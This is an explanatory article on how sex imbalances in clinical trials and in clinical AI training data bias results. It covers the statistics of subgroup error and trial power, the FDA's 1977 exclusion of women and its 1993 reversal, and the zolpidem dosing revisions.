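# When the Training Population Misses the Patients: Sex Gaps in Clinical Trials and in Clinical AI

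## How a result can be right on average and wrong for women

A sex gap in medical evidence exists when a drug dose, device, diagnostic test or prediction model works better for one sex than the other, at least partly because of who took part in the research. In the United States, a guideline from the drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept most women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials from 1977 to 1993. Women remained a minority in many later trials of heart drugs and devices. Clinical AI has brought the problem back in another form, because developers fit a system to some patients' records or images and hospitals then use it on other patients.

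The *training population* is the people whose data determine a dose, a cut-off or a model's parameters. For a drug or device, these are the trial participants. The *deployment population* is the people doctors then use the drug, device, test or model on. A published result can be correct as an average over the training population and still be misleading for half of the deployment population.

### The arithmetic of an average

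The overall error of a test or model is a weighted sum of its errors in each group:

$$E = \sum_g w_g\, e_g$$

Here $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the people tested and $e_g$ is its error rate. Suppose a model errs on 10% of men and 20% of women. If the test set is 94% male, as was the data for a kidney-injury model trained on US veterans, the overall error rate is 0.94 × 10% + 0.06 × 20% = 10.6%. In a hospital where half the patients are women, the same model's error rate is 15%.

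A reader who sees only the 10.6% overall error cannot tell whether the model errs equally often for women and men. Women's results also have little effect on that figure, which would rise only to 11.8% if the model erred on 40% of women. Reporting results separately for women and men, known as sex-disaggregated reporting, solves this problem because any hospital can then calculate the overall error for its own mix of women and men. But this calculation is accurate only if the error rate measured in women at one place holds for women at another.

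### Three ways the populations can differ

Statisticians call it *subgroup distribution shift* when the mix of groups, or the way data relate to outcomes within a group, changes between training and use. In the example above, only the mix changes, with women going from 6% of patients to 50%. *Change is Hard* (2023), a machine-learning paper on such shifts, distinguishes groups that are rare in the training data from groups that are missing. Researchers can roughly estimate the error for women if the data include a few of them, but if there are none, they have no estimate to reweight for the new mix.

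Inputs or disease rates can also differ within a group. Women at the new hospital may be older than those in the training data, or the disease may be rarer among them. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, define two idealized forms of such differences. Under covariate shift, the groups have different inputs, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk in each group. Under label shift, the disease is more common in one group, but patients who have it look alike in both.

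Label shift, a difference in how common a disease is between groups, can make a positive test result less reliable for women than for men. A test might detect 90% of sick people and correctly clear 90% of healthy ones, regardless of sex. If 20% of the men tested and 5% of the women have the disease, a positive result is correct 69% of the time for men but only 32% of the time for women.

The last possibility is that the relation between input and outcome itself differs by group. For example, the same blood value may carry a different risk in women, or the same disease may produce different signs. Suppose a given value means a 10% risk for men and a 20% risk for women, and is equally common in both. A model without sex among its inputs can only learn the average. Trained on 94% male data, it will predict 10.6%, which is close to right for men but about half the true risk for women. Trained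 on balanced data, it will predict 15%, which is too high for men and too low for women. In simulations, Pfohl and colleagues found this miscalibration whenever the relation differed and the model lacked group membership as an input, except when group membership could be inferred from the other inputs. Adding group membership as an input restored calibration.

### What more data can repair

It is tempting to treat all of this as a shortage of women in the data. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the error gap between two groups into variance, bias and noise. Variance is error from a small sample: a different draw of patients would have produced a different model. Bias, in this statistical sense, comes from a type of model too simple to fit both groups. Noise is what even the best possible model would get wrong, because the recorded variables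 do not settle the outcome. As a group's sample size $n$ grows, its error falls roughly along the curve

$$\alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$$

Adding more women to the data shrinks $\alpha n^{-\beta}$ but does not change $\delta$, which contains the noise and any lasting bias. To lower the noise, researchers have to measure new variables.

If the only problem is that women were rare in the training data, the right repair is to collect more data from them. The same is true if the training set lacked a subgroup, such as women over 80. When disease rates differ between groups, *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a paper on bias in medical imaging, suggests that resampling the existing data by group may be sound in theory. If the relation between the inputs and the outcome differs by sex, data from women are necessary but not enough, because the model also needs sex, or the underlying factor it stands for, as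 an input.

Faulty labels are a separate problem. If doctors have systematically missed a disease in women, the records list sick women as healthy, and a larger data set repeats the error while making the result look more certain. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) treats such mislabelling as distinct from differences in population or disease rate for this reason. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) warns that correcting it may require tedious relabelling. *Representation Matters* (2021) generally supports targeted data collection but makes an exception for measurement errors.

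Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one US hospital, added up to 1,000 from another, and repeated this across 12 hospitals. At one hospital, adding patients from any source raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients but lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". Adding patients only from one group did not reliably improve accuracy for that group. A group's accuracy did track the gap between the model's rate of positive predictions for the group and the group's true rate. The groups were ethnic, the samples were small and most of the added data came from other hospitals, so the result is only a weak argument against recruiting more women into a study. It is a stronger reason to measure the error in women again after their numbers rise, rather than assume that it has fallen.

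### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

The most common single measure of a clinical model's performance is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. To calculate the AUC for women alone, researchers pair every woman who has the condition with every woman who does not, then find the share of pairs in which the model ranks the woman with the condition higher.

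A pooled AUC barely reflects how well a model separates sick women from healthy women. If women make up 6% of the sample and disease rates are equal in both sexes, only 0.36% of all sick-healthy pairs (0.06 × 0.06) consist of two women. A model could therefore rank sick women against healthy women no better than chance, with little effect on the published AUC.

The AUC also does not depend on the size of the predicted risks, so halving every woman's prediction leaves the AUC among women unchanged. It therefore does not measure *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the event occurs. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk have the event. A model can be calibrated for a whole population but not for one sex. The model that predicts 10.6% for everyone with a certain blood value is perfectly calibrated across its training population,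 but women with that value fall ill at nearly twice the predicted rate.

Doctors usually act on a risk only when it passes a *decision threshold*, which fixes both the sensitivity (the share of sick people the test flags) and the specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). If scores run lower in women, a threshold chosen on men will miss more sick women, even if the scores rank women's risk very well. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a model for detecting an enlarged heart whose sensitivity varied much more than its AUC, which measures ranking. Across patient subgroups that an algorithm picked out, the AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 and the sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.98. Sensitivity differed significantly from that of the remaining patients in 6 of 17 subgroups, but the AUC did so in only one.

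Differences in a model's performance between women and men are sometimes unavoidable. When a disease is more common in one sex, an imperfect model cannot be calibrated for both and also have equal false positive and false negative rates for both, a known result that Chen and colleagues restate. Pfohl and colleagues add that performance gaps can persist even with unlimited, representative data and the best possible model, because the groups themselves differ. A difference in sensitivity is therefore a reason to look for a cause, but it does not prove that the training population was at fault.

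### Why trials miss sex differences

For a drug or device, the matching question is whether the treatment *effect* differs between women and men. Researchers check this with an interaction test, which compares the two effects with each other. The trouble is precision. Take a trial of $N$ patients, half of them on the treatment, with a share $p$ of women and the same outcome variance $\sigma^2$ in every group. The overall effect is the treated average minus the untreated average, and its variance is $4\sigma^2/N$. The effect in women rests on only $pN$ patients, so its variance is $4\sigma^2/(pN)$; for men it is $4\sigma^2/((1-p)N)$. The variance of the difference between the two effects is the sum of these, as Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power*, derive. Relative to the overall effect, that makes

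$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p}$$

A trial would have to grow by the same ratio to measure the sex difference as precisely as it measures the overall effect. If the difference is half as large as the overall effect, the trial would have to grow by another factor of four to have the same chance of detecting it.

| Women's share | Variance of the sex difference, relative to the overall effect | Growth in trial size to detect a difference half the overall effect |
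|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 16 times |
| 20% | 6.25 | 25 times |
| 6% | 17.7 | 71 times |

At 6%, women's side of the sum supplies 16.7 of the 17.7, so recruiting more men would hardly help.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) calculates that a balanced trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting its overall effect has a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. Trials that do detect the interaction overstate it more than threefold on average. The factor of 16 assumes that interactions are about half the size of main effects, which Gelman acknowledges is a guess. If a treatment worked only in men, a balanced trial would need no extra patients to detect the difference. The required sample size rises quickly for smaller differences, and *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) puts it at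 100 times the original or more once the interaction is under a fifth of the overall effect.

### Differences that are not there

Many researchers skip the interaction test and run the main analysis separately in each sex. This can produce an apparent sex difference even when the treatment works equally well in both. If a trial with 80% power has equal numbers of women and men, each half has only about 50% power. *p value variability and subgroup testing* (2021) points out that the result will then be significant in only one sex about half the time. When Brookes and colleagues simulated trials with no subgroup difference, separate tests falsely indicated a difference in 7% to 66% of cases, depending on whether the treatment worked overall. Interaction tests did so in the expected 5%.

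This mistake has harmed patients. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* (Hextrum and Bennett, 2018) describes a 1978 trial of aspirin in people at risk of stroke, whose subgroup analysis suggested no benefit in women. Only 179 of its 585 patients were women, which by the formula above makes the variance of the sex difference 4.7 times that of the overall effect. The FDA nevertheless approved aspirin for use after a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke, in men only. The labelling proposed in 1988 still limited this use to men (Federal Register, 1998), and the FDA did not approve it for women until 1998.

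Testing many subgroups raises the risk of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level carry a 40% chance of at least one. Investigators in ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in some 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, showed the problem by sorting patients by star sign. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) reports that aspirin plainly saved lives overall, with 804 deaths against 1,016, but that among patients born under Libra or Gemini there were 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 without.

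*Evaluation of reported claims of sex-based differences in treatment effects across meta-analyses* (Kastrati and colleagues, 2025) examined 115 such claims and found statistical support for only 27. Another 39 were fallacious, 29 of them because they relied on a significant effect in one sex and not in the other. Most of the rest came without the data needed to check them. *Sex based subgroup differences in randomized controlled trials* (Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues, 2016) used trial data from Cochrane reviews, which pool trials on a question. It found a significant interaction between sex and treatment in 8 of 109 treatment-outcome pairs, or 7%, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance alone.

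Wallach and colleagues read this as a sign that real differences are rare. The power calculation makes that reading less secure. If every treatment had a sex difference half the size of its overall effect, balanced trials of ordinary size would detect only about 10% of them, and the observed 7% is between that figure and the 5% expected by chance. The data are evidence against large differences being common, since tests would detect those much more often, but they provide little evidence about modest ones.

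### What "sex" stands for

*Sex* refers to biological attributes such as chromosomes, hormones and anatomy, and *gender* to social roles and identity. Medical records often have a single field for both, and either can affect a result. Hormones may change how a patient responds to a drug, while social expectations may change how soon a patient seeks care or what a doctor prescribes.

Even when a difference between women and men is well established, its cause remains uncertain, because sex is correlated with weight, height, hormones and the treatment people receive. Pfohl and colleagues account for this by treating group membership only as a marker for unmeasured factors that are distributed differently between groups, not as a direct cause. Women in heart-drug trials often differ from the men at the outset, and *Sex-related differences in cardiovascular pharmacotherapy* (2025) criticizes many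 analyses for failing to adjust for age, baseline risk or other illnesses.

The right way to address a sex difference depends on its cause. Some studies report more bleeding in women on drugs that prevent clots, and *Adequate enrollment of women in cardiovascular drug trials* (2022) attributes this at least partly to excess dosing. If doctors are giving smaller patients too much, they should adjust the dose to the patient's size, which would also protect small men. A warning that women bleed more would not correct the dose, and might lead some doctors to withhold a drug that works.

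## The 1977 guideline that kept women out of early drug trials

In September 1977 the FDA published *General Considerations for the Clinical Evaluation of Drugs*, a guideline for companies and doctors testing new medicines. The agency recommended that they leave women "of childbearing potential" out of the earliest trials. It defined such a woman as a "premenopausal female capable of becoming pregnant", which included single women, women on the pill and women whose husbands had had a vasectomy. In *Impact of Current Federal Regulations on the Inclusion of Female Subjects*, Merton objects that this definition treats all women as "constantly poised for reproductive activity". Women in prison could take part, because the FDA did not expect them to become pregnant there.

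A new drug normally passes through three phases of human trials before approval. *Women's Health* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), describes what each is for. Phase 1 finds the drug's toxic effects and safe doses, phase 2 tests on a small scale whether it works, and phase 3 tests this on a large scale and monitors side effects. The FDA's restriction covered phase 1 and early phase 2. Women could join later in phase 2 once there was some evidence that the drug worked and the company had finished certain animal studies, including birth defect studies. For phase 3, the FDA wanted the full set of animal reproduction studies.

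The FDA made an exception for drugs that might save or prolong life. A woman could take such a drug even in phase 1 if the researchers told her about any missing animal studies, tested her for pregnancy and advised her on contraception.

The guideline was not legally binding. Robert Temple, who headed the FDA's drug evaluation office, maintained that researchers need not read it as requiring them to exclude women, but Merton notes that few researchers seemed to agree. Companies wanted the FDA to accept their data, and their lawyers had reason to fear that a court would treat the guideline as the accepted standard of conduct.

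### Thalidomide, DES and the fear of lawsuits

Two drugs taken during pregnancy led to the policy. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also used against nausea in early pregnancy, went on sale in 1958 and was available without prescription in 20 countries. By 1962, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Women and Health Research* (1994), it had harmed about 8,000 children, many of them born with severely malformed limbs. The United States had not approved it, but the manufacturer had supplied it to doctors there for "investigation", and they gave it to many women. The second drug, diethylstilbestrol (DES), was a synthetic hormone that doctors widely prescribed in the 1940s and 1950s to prevent miscarriage, although large controlled trials had shown that it did not work. Around 20 years later, some daughters of women who had taken it developed a rare vaginal cancer.

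The FDA's reasoning had some force, because Phase 1 trials often start before the animal studies on birth defects are finished, and they offer participants no clear medical benefit. Companies also worried that a child injured in the womb might sue. In many states the child could sue on reaching adulthood, and lawyers doubted that the mother's consent would protect the company.

Thalidomide, though, is an odd argument for all-male trials. Johnson and Fee's *Women's Participation in Clinical Research* reports that the drug's makers were liable because they had tested too little and ignored signs of harm. Testing only men would hardly have protected them, since they sold the drug to women. The DES lawsuits likewise concerned ordinary medical practice, not formal research. Excluding women from trials also did little to keep untested drugs away from fetuses, because women of childbearing age could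 take the drugs after approval, in much larger numbers and without a trial's pregnancy tests.

The FDA was also less cautious about men. Johnson and Fee point out that trials in men could go ahead even after a drug had caused reproductive harm in male animals, depending on factors such as the kind of harm, the dose and the disease.

### What was lost in the early phases

The main loss was information about dose. In phase 1, researchers give small groups of people increasing doses, watch for side effects and measure how much of the drug reaches the blood. Later trials then test one or a few doses from the range that phase 1 found acceptable. For a drug that people swallow, total exposure (the blood concentration added up over time) is

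$$\text{exposure} = \frac{F \times \text{dose}}{\text{clearance}}$$

where $F$ is the fraction of the dose that reaches the bloodstream and *clearance* is the volume of blood freed of the drug per minute. Suppose clearance is 30% lower in women. The same pill then gives them 1/0.7 = 1.43 times the exposure, so a woman would need only 70% of the dose to match a man.

A phase 1 trial needs only about 20 women and 20 men for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, if exposure varies by about 40% among people of the same sex. The consequences of that difference are much harder to detect in phase 3, because sex differences in outcomes can require trials many times the usual size. If every woman in phase 3 takes the dose chosen for men, the trial can show that the drug works in women and how often it harms them, but even a very large trial cannot show whether a lower dose would have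 worked as well.

There was already evidence that women and men can process drugs differently. GAO gave the example of propranolol, a common heart and blood-pressure drug. After identical doses, women had higher concentrations in their blood for hours longer than men. Researchers also could not study the effects of the menstrual cycle or the pill in early trials without younger women. About a quarter of women of childbearing age used oral contraceptives, which some epilepsy drugs make less effective. Yet manufacturers had studied interactions with hormones or contraceptives for only about a tenth of the new drugs in GAO's survey.

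There is no good count of how many women took part in phase 1 trials in these years, and GAO did not try to produce one. The FDA acknowledged in 1993 that women had generally been absent from phase 1 and the earliest phase 2 trials, except those for life-threatening illnesses. Schmucker and Vesell's survey of a leading clinical pharmacology journal, which the Institute of Medicine summarizes, provides indirect evidence. Men-only trials rose from 27% of the total in 1969–71 to 38% in 1989–91. The rise is consistent with the guideline having an effect, but comparing two periods cannot rule out other causes.

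### How far exclusion spread

The best-known trials that left out women were large heart studies. The Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial enrolled 12,866 men to test whether treating high cholesterol, high blood pressure and smoking would prevent heart disease. The Physicians' Health Study gave aspirin or a placebo to 22,071 male doctors. The Coronary Drug Project tested cholesterol-related drugs in men who had already had a heart attack.

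The 1977 guideline restricted early drug trials, so it does not explain why these large studies of treatment or prevention were all male. Officials told GAO that adding women to the aspirin study would have raised its cost. Others defended the all-male designs by pointing to an apparent epidemic of heart disease among middle-aged men. Women typically develop the disease 10 to 15 years later, so fewer events would occur among women in a study of middle-aged people. But heart disease was also the leading cause of death in women, and doctors did not know whether the aspirin result applied to their female patients.

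The aspirin study featured in the June 1990 testimony that brought the issue to public attention. Nadel (1990), in *National Institutes of Health*, told a House subcommittee that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had barely carried out its 1986 policy of encouraging studies to include women. GAO staff had reviewed about 50 recent grant applications. About a fifth gave no information on the participants' sex, and over a third promised to include both sexes without giving proportions. In one case, reviewers approved an all-male study of coronary artery disease on the grounds that the disease affects men disproportionately. These findings concerned NIH's procedures, and GAO could not say how many women were in NIH-funded studies because NIH had no usable records.

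GAO's 1992 report did contain numbers. It covered 53 drugs that the FDA had approved between January 1988 and June 1991, using questionnaires that the manufacturers filled in about their US phase 2 and phase 3 trials. Every drug's trials had included some women. GAO then compared women's share of the participants with their share of the patients who had the disease:

| Women's share of participants, compared with their share of patients | All 53 drugs | 13 heart and blood-vessel drugs |
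|---|---|---|
| Within 10 percentage points | 20 | 1 |
| 11 to 20 points lower | 21 | 5 |
| More than 20 points lower | 12 | 7 |

Across the 13 heart and blood-vessel drugs, women's share of participants ranged from 15% to 69%, with a median of 32%. GAO put women's share of heart disease patients at about 50%. According to the questionnaires, 14 drugs had all-male phase 2 trials and eight had all-female ones. In phase 3, seven drugs had all-male trials and five had all-female ones.

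The FDA disagreed that women were missing from late-stage trials and cited two of its own surveys. In 1983 its staff examined 11 pending drug applications, chosen because the files were at hand. Women were the majority in trials of arthritis drugs and about half in trials of a sleeping pill and two antibiotics, while trials of two heart drugs were about two-thirds male. The second survey covered nearly all the drugs approved in 1988, including two heart and blood-vessel drugs whose trials were 59% and 67% male. The agency concluded that the mix of men and women in trials mostly matched the mix among people with the disease.

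The two agencies reported similar figures for heart drugs but disagreed about the right comparison. The FDA noted that about two-thirds of the participants in these heart trials were under 60, an age at which men have more heart disease than women. GAO compared the participants with patients of all ages. GAO's comparison is better for judging whether a drug suits the people who will take it, because they include women in their seventies. A trial can match the sex ratio of disease at age 55 and still leave out most female patients. Age limits made this worse. A review that GAO cites found that almost two-thirds of studies of heart attack treatments since 1960 had excluded people over 75, and that only 20% of patients across all the studies were women.

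Beyond heart disease the record is mixed. A committee of the Institute of Medicine gathered counts from many sources, among them these:

| What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| 293 trials in an NIH inventory, 1979 | 268 included both sexes |
| 21 trials in the journal *Controlled Clinical Trials*, to 1993 | 93% of 78,840 participants were men |
| National Cancer Institute treatment trials, 1992 | 56% of 22,483 participants were women |
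| National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute trials, May 1993 | Of 49 trials, 1 was all male and 8 were all female |
| Federally funded AIDS trials, 1987–1990 | 6.7% of 11,909 participants were women |
| Drug studies at the University of Wisconsin, 1989–1990, without phase 1 | 28 of 169 excluded fertile women |

The figures conflict partly because some count trials and others count people. The Physicians' Health Study is only one of hundreds of trials, but it enrolled 22,071 men. The Wisconsin figure is the most direct evidence that companies and researchers extended the exclusion to later phases, although it comes from a single university and five in six of the studies it covers had no such rule. The AIDS figure is low even though the FDA had exempted life-threatening diseases from its restriction. The study that reported it attributed this more to demographic and geographic factors than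 to the design of particular trials.

The committee concluded that the evidence was too thin to tell whether women had taken part in clinical research overall as much as men. It did find evidence that women had been excluded from research on heart disease and AIDS or included in very low numbers. The counts support this narrower finding better than the common claim that medicine before 1993 studied only men.

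### Enrolled but not analysed

There was much less dispute about what happened to women's data after they had joined a trial. Manufacturers had looked for sex differences in side effects for only 25 of the 53 drugs in GAO's survey. They had checked whether women and men responded differently to the drug's action for 14 drugs. They had screened blood levels by sex, the check most likely to reveal a wrong dose, for only five.

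The FDA issued guidelines in 1988 that called for analysis by sex, but when its staff reviewed pending applications in 1992, only 54% included such an analysis for safety and 43% for effectiveness. David Kessler, the agency's commissioner, later said in the FDA's *Charge to the Workshop* that women's enrolment had generally matched how common the disease was in women, but that researchers had not routinely analysed the results by sex.

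FDA officials argued that even the drugs with a low share of women had been tested on enough of them to reveal important differences. Their rule of thumb was 250 to 1,000 women per drug. By that standard 17 of the 53 drugs fell short, including five heart and blood-vessel drugs, although some had fewer than 250 participants of either sex. Enough women will reveal a difference only if someone tests for it, and whether 250 is enough depends on the size of the difference. If 250 women and 750 men take a drug and a side effect affects 20% of the women and 10% of the men, a test will detect the gap more than nine times in ten. If the rates are 13% and 10%, it will detect the gap only about one time in four.

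### The pressure for reversal

In the 1970s, after DES, women's health groups campaigned for better consent procedures and stronger protection from research. Johnson and Fee credit AIDS activists with the first real challenge to this protective approach. The activists argued that for people with a fatal disease and no good treatment, a trial could be the only way to get a promising drug. Under pressure from them, the FDA widened access to experimental drugs in 1987. Women's health advocates adopted the activists' argument and tactics to call for more women in trials. They had allies among the growing number of female doctors and in Congress, where Patricia Schroeder, Olympia Snowe and Henry Waxman had requested the GAO reviews.

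Their ethical case rested on autonomy. The guideline treated women as unable to reliably avoid pregnancy, and it did not let them decide for themselves whether a possible risk to a possible fetus outweighed everything else. The usual reply, that a future child cannot consent to the risk, is a reason to prevent pregnancy during a trial, but not to exclude a woman who is not going to conceive. Pregnancy tests and contraception can largely prevent such pregnancies. Kessler made a similar point in the Los Angeles Times' *FDA to Change Drug Research Policy on Women* in March 1993, saying that modern contraception made the near-total restriction unnecessary.

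Advocates also argued that the rule discouraged researchers from enrolling women in later trials, which the FDA had never meant to close to them. By then the agency also accepted part of the scientific case, concluding that the restriction had deprived researchers of information useful for designing later trials and might have delayed the discovery of sex differences.

### What the FDA asked for in 1993

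On July 22, 1993, the FDA published its new guideline, withdrawing the 1977 restriction as an "unnecessary Federal impediment". The agency left decisions about women's participation to investigators, patients and the ethics committees that review each trial. Women could now enter phase 1 before the animal reproduction studies were complete. The FDA recommended pregnancy tests and counselling on contraception or abstinence, and expected researchers to tell participants what was not yet known about risks to a fetus.

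The FDA also asked companies to analyse both effectiveness and side effects by sex. It suggested measuring drug levels in women's and men's blood in the ordinary course of trials and comparing them. The FDA's *Gender Studies in Product Development* lists further questions for companies to explore: whether the menstrual cycle, menopause, oestrogen treatment or the contraceptive pill changes a drug's blood levels, and whether the drug changes the blood levels of the pill. The agency warned that an apparent sex difference might come from body size, smoking or another illness.

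The FDA's 1993 guideline did not require anyone to enrol women, and it set no quotas. The agency preferred trials with both sexes to separate trials for each, and it expected the "interplay of ethical, social, medical, legal and political forces" to bring more women into early studies. GAO had recommended that the FDA *require* analysis by sex, but a guideline could only recommend it. The NIH Revitalization Act, enacted the month before, made including women a legal condition of NIH-funded research but did not bind companies testing drugs with their own money. Some years later, *FDA Plans to Get Tough On Clinical Trials That Don't Include Women*, in Oncology News International, reported that about a quarter of some 4,000 recent trials examined still excluded women solely because they could become pregnant.

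## Two drug doses: zolpidem and digoxin

Zolpidem, a sleeping pill best known as Ambien, is the most famous example of a drug whose standard dose was too high for many women. Digoxin, a heart drug, is a rarer kind of case because a large trial suggested that it raised women's risk of death but not men's. Women took part in the research on both drugs, and the problem was how researchers and regulators handled the women's results.

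### What the FDA knew in 1992

The FDA approved zolpidem in 1992, and the standard dose became 10 mg at bedtime for both women and men. *Sex matters* (2014), a CBS News television report, quotes the agency's original review, which noted that two measures of the drug in the blood were about 45% higher in women. The reviewer could not draw a firm conclusion because the company had supplied too little detail on the study's design and on individual patients, and the FDA did not follow up. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told CBS that this was "business as usual" at the time, since nobody had evidence that the difference mattered.

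The early trials also included women, although their numbers varied widely. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report For Zolpidem-containing medicinal products* (2014) describes the three main trials that compared 5 mg with higher doses. One had 34 participants, only two of them women. Another enrolled 71 women and 43 men with chronic insomnia. In the largest, 462 healthy volunteers took a single dose before a night in a sleep laboratory. Its estimate of how much faster people fell asleep on 10 mg was less precise for women, with a confidence interval 2.6 times as wide as the men's.

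All three trials were mainly about sleep. To judge whether women's higher blood levels were dangerous, the FDA also needed to know how much zolpidem a person could have in their blood the next morning and still drive safely. It took up that question only when a company applied to sell a zolpidem pill to be taken in the middle of the night.

### The pill for the middle of the night

In 2008 Transcept Pharmaceuticals asked the FDA to approve Intermezzo, a low-dose zolpidem tablet that dissolves under the tongue. It was for people who wake in the night and cannot get back to sleep. The company proposed 3.5 mg for all adults under 65. Someone who took the tablet at three in the morning might be driving at seven, so the amount of zolpidem left in the blood after four hours was critical.

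The FDA rejected the application in October 2009. Parepally (2011), in the agency's *Clinical Pharmacology and Biopharmaceutics Review* of the drug, explains that average blood levels four hours after a dose were similar to levels that published studies had linked to impaired driving. The agency also worried that people would take a second tablet or take one too late in the night.

Transcept responded with a driving study of 20 healthy men and 20 healthy women. Each took Intermezzo, a placebo and zopiclone (another sleeping pill, known to impair driving) on different nights and then drove on a highway. The researchers measured how much the car weaved within its lane. By their threshold, 10 of the 40 drivers were impaired three hours after taking Intermezzo and five after four hours. All four cases of marked sleepiness on the drug were in women, and one of the tests had to stop early. Yet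 *Making a 'sex-difference fact'* (Zhao, DiMarco and colleagues, 2023) reports that the FDA's own review found men and women equally likely to be among the people who reacted most strongly.

Nobody took blood samples in the study, so the FDA could see that some people drove badly but not whether they were the people with the most zolpidem in their blood. It asked Transcept to search its other studies for characteristics, such as sex and weight, that might explain the impairment. In those studies, 20 of the 25 people with the highest exposure were women. In one of the studies, six of 20 women but none of 10 men had more than 50 nanograms of zolpidem per millilitre of blood (ng/mL) four hours after a 3.5 mg dose.

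The FDA rejected Intermezzo again in July 2011, pointing out that women's drug levels were 40% to 70% higher than men's at the same dose. It told Transcept to lower the highest morning levels, for example by changing the dose or the choice of patients. In September Transcept proposed 1.75 mg for women and 3.5 mg for men.

The FDA judged the new doses against a limit of 40 ng/mL because that was about the average blood level in women three hours after 3.5 mg, when the driving study had found significant impairment. Parepally estimated that four hours after the new doses, only 0.1% of women and about 1% of men would be above this limit. The company ran no new trial. For most of the studies, it calculated women's levels at 1.75 mg by halving their levels at 3.5 mg, which is reasonable because blood levels of zolpidem rise in proportion to the dose. The evidence that the lower dose worked came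 from an earlier sleep-laboratory study of 82 people, in which 60% of women fell asleep within 20 minutes on 1.75 mg, compared with 63% of men on 3.5 mg.

The FDA approved Intermezzo on these terms in November 2011. Zhao and colleagues call the two doses a "pragmatic concession" that let Transcept secure approval without further research. They point out that 1.75 mg had also worked in men. The company could have proposed that dose for everyone, but used the result only to support a lower dose for women.

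### Halving the dose in 2013

The Intermezzo review led the FDA to look again at the older zolpidem products, which some nine million Americans took in 2011. It had blood measurements from about 250 women and 250 men who had taken 10 mg. It also had new driving-simulation and laboratory studies, from which it concluded that levels above about 50 ng/mL could impair driving enough to raise the risk of a crash. FDA's *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs* (2013) gives the share of people still above that limit about eight hours after a dose:

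| Product and dose | Women above 50 ng/mL | Men above 50 ng/mL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tablet, 10 mg | 15% | 3% |
| Extended-release tablet, 12.5 mg | 33% | 25% |
| Extended-release tablet, 6.25 mg | 15% | 5% |

On January 10, 2013, the FDA told zolpidem manufacturers to cut the recommended starting dose for women from 10 mg to 5 mg, and from 12.5 mg to 6.25 mg for the extended-release tablet. The label was to advise doctors to consider the lower doses for men too. Patients of either sex could go up to the old dose if the lower one did not work.

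Clearance figures show how large the cut was. Greenblatt and colleagues (2019), in *Zolpidem and Gender*, put women's clearance at 236 mL per minute on average, against 364 for men. Lower clearance means higher exposure, so at the same dose women's exposure relative to men's is

$$\frac{364}{236} = 1.54$$

If women take half the dose, the ratio of their exposure to men's falls to 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77, so the average woman on 5 mg gets 23% less exposure than the average man on 10 mg. A dose of about 6.5 mg would match his exposure. The FDA cut the dose by more than equal exposure requires, but tablets come in 5 mg and 10 mg, and the agency was trying to keep people below a limit.

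When women's average level is about 1.5 times men's, the share of women above a limit can be five times as large, because the limit lies far out in the tail. Suppose the logarithms of the morning levels follow a bell curve and levels vary by about 50% among people of the same sex. If 3% of men are above 50 ng/mL, raising every level by half puts 15% above it, the share the FDA reported for women. Halving the dose would then leave fewer than 1% of women over the limit.

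The same table shows a problem with setting the dose by sex. A man on the 12.5 mg extended-release tablet was more likely to be over the limit (25%) than a woman on the standard 10 mg tablet (15%). The FDA considered 15% high enough to halve women's dose, but it still let men start on 12.5 mg. And 85% of women on the 10 mg tablet were below the limit, so most of those who moved to 5 mg had not been over it.

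Estimates of the tail also depend heavily on sample size. The Intermezzo review had estimated from only 23 women that 3% would be above 50 ng/mL eight hours after a 10 mg tablet. The 2013 notice, with ten times as many women, put the share at 15%.

The origin of the 50 ng/mL limit is less clear. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, quotes FDA officials who wrote that the Intermezzo driving study had "revealed significant impairment" in patients above that level. But the FDA's reviewer recorded that the study included no blood sampling. The officials may have combined its driving results with blood levels from other studies, as the agency had done to set the 40 ng/mL limit.

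### Sex or body weight?

Women weigh less than men on average, so the same pill gives them a larger dose per kilogram. The sources disagree on whether that explains the whole difference.

Zhao and colleagues stress that adjusting for weight removes most of the sex difference. Transcept compared women's and men's exposure in five studies. Three showed a statistically significant sex difference before the company adjusted for weight, and none did afterwards. In one study, men's adjusted exposure was higher than women's. But the FDA's reviewer noted that in three of the same five studies, levels were still about 30% higher in women after the adjustment, and found no significant correlation between weight and clearance. FDA's *Questions and Answers* on the 2013 decision also reports no evident relationship between blood levels and body weight.

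The European regulator's estimate falls in between. The regulator attributed about half of women's 45% higher exposure to weight and found that the remaining difference, about 25%, was not statistically significant. Transcept's first study gives a similar result. Its 11 women weighed 67.4 kg on average and had 1.5 times the exposure of its 13 men, who weighed 80.3 kg. If clearance rises in proportion to weight, the weight difference accounts for a ratio of 80.3/67.4 = 1.19, leaving a factor of about 1.25 unexplained.

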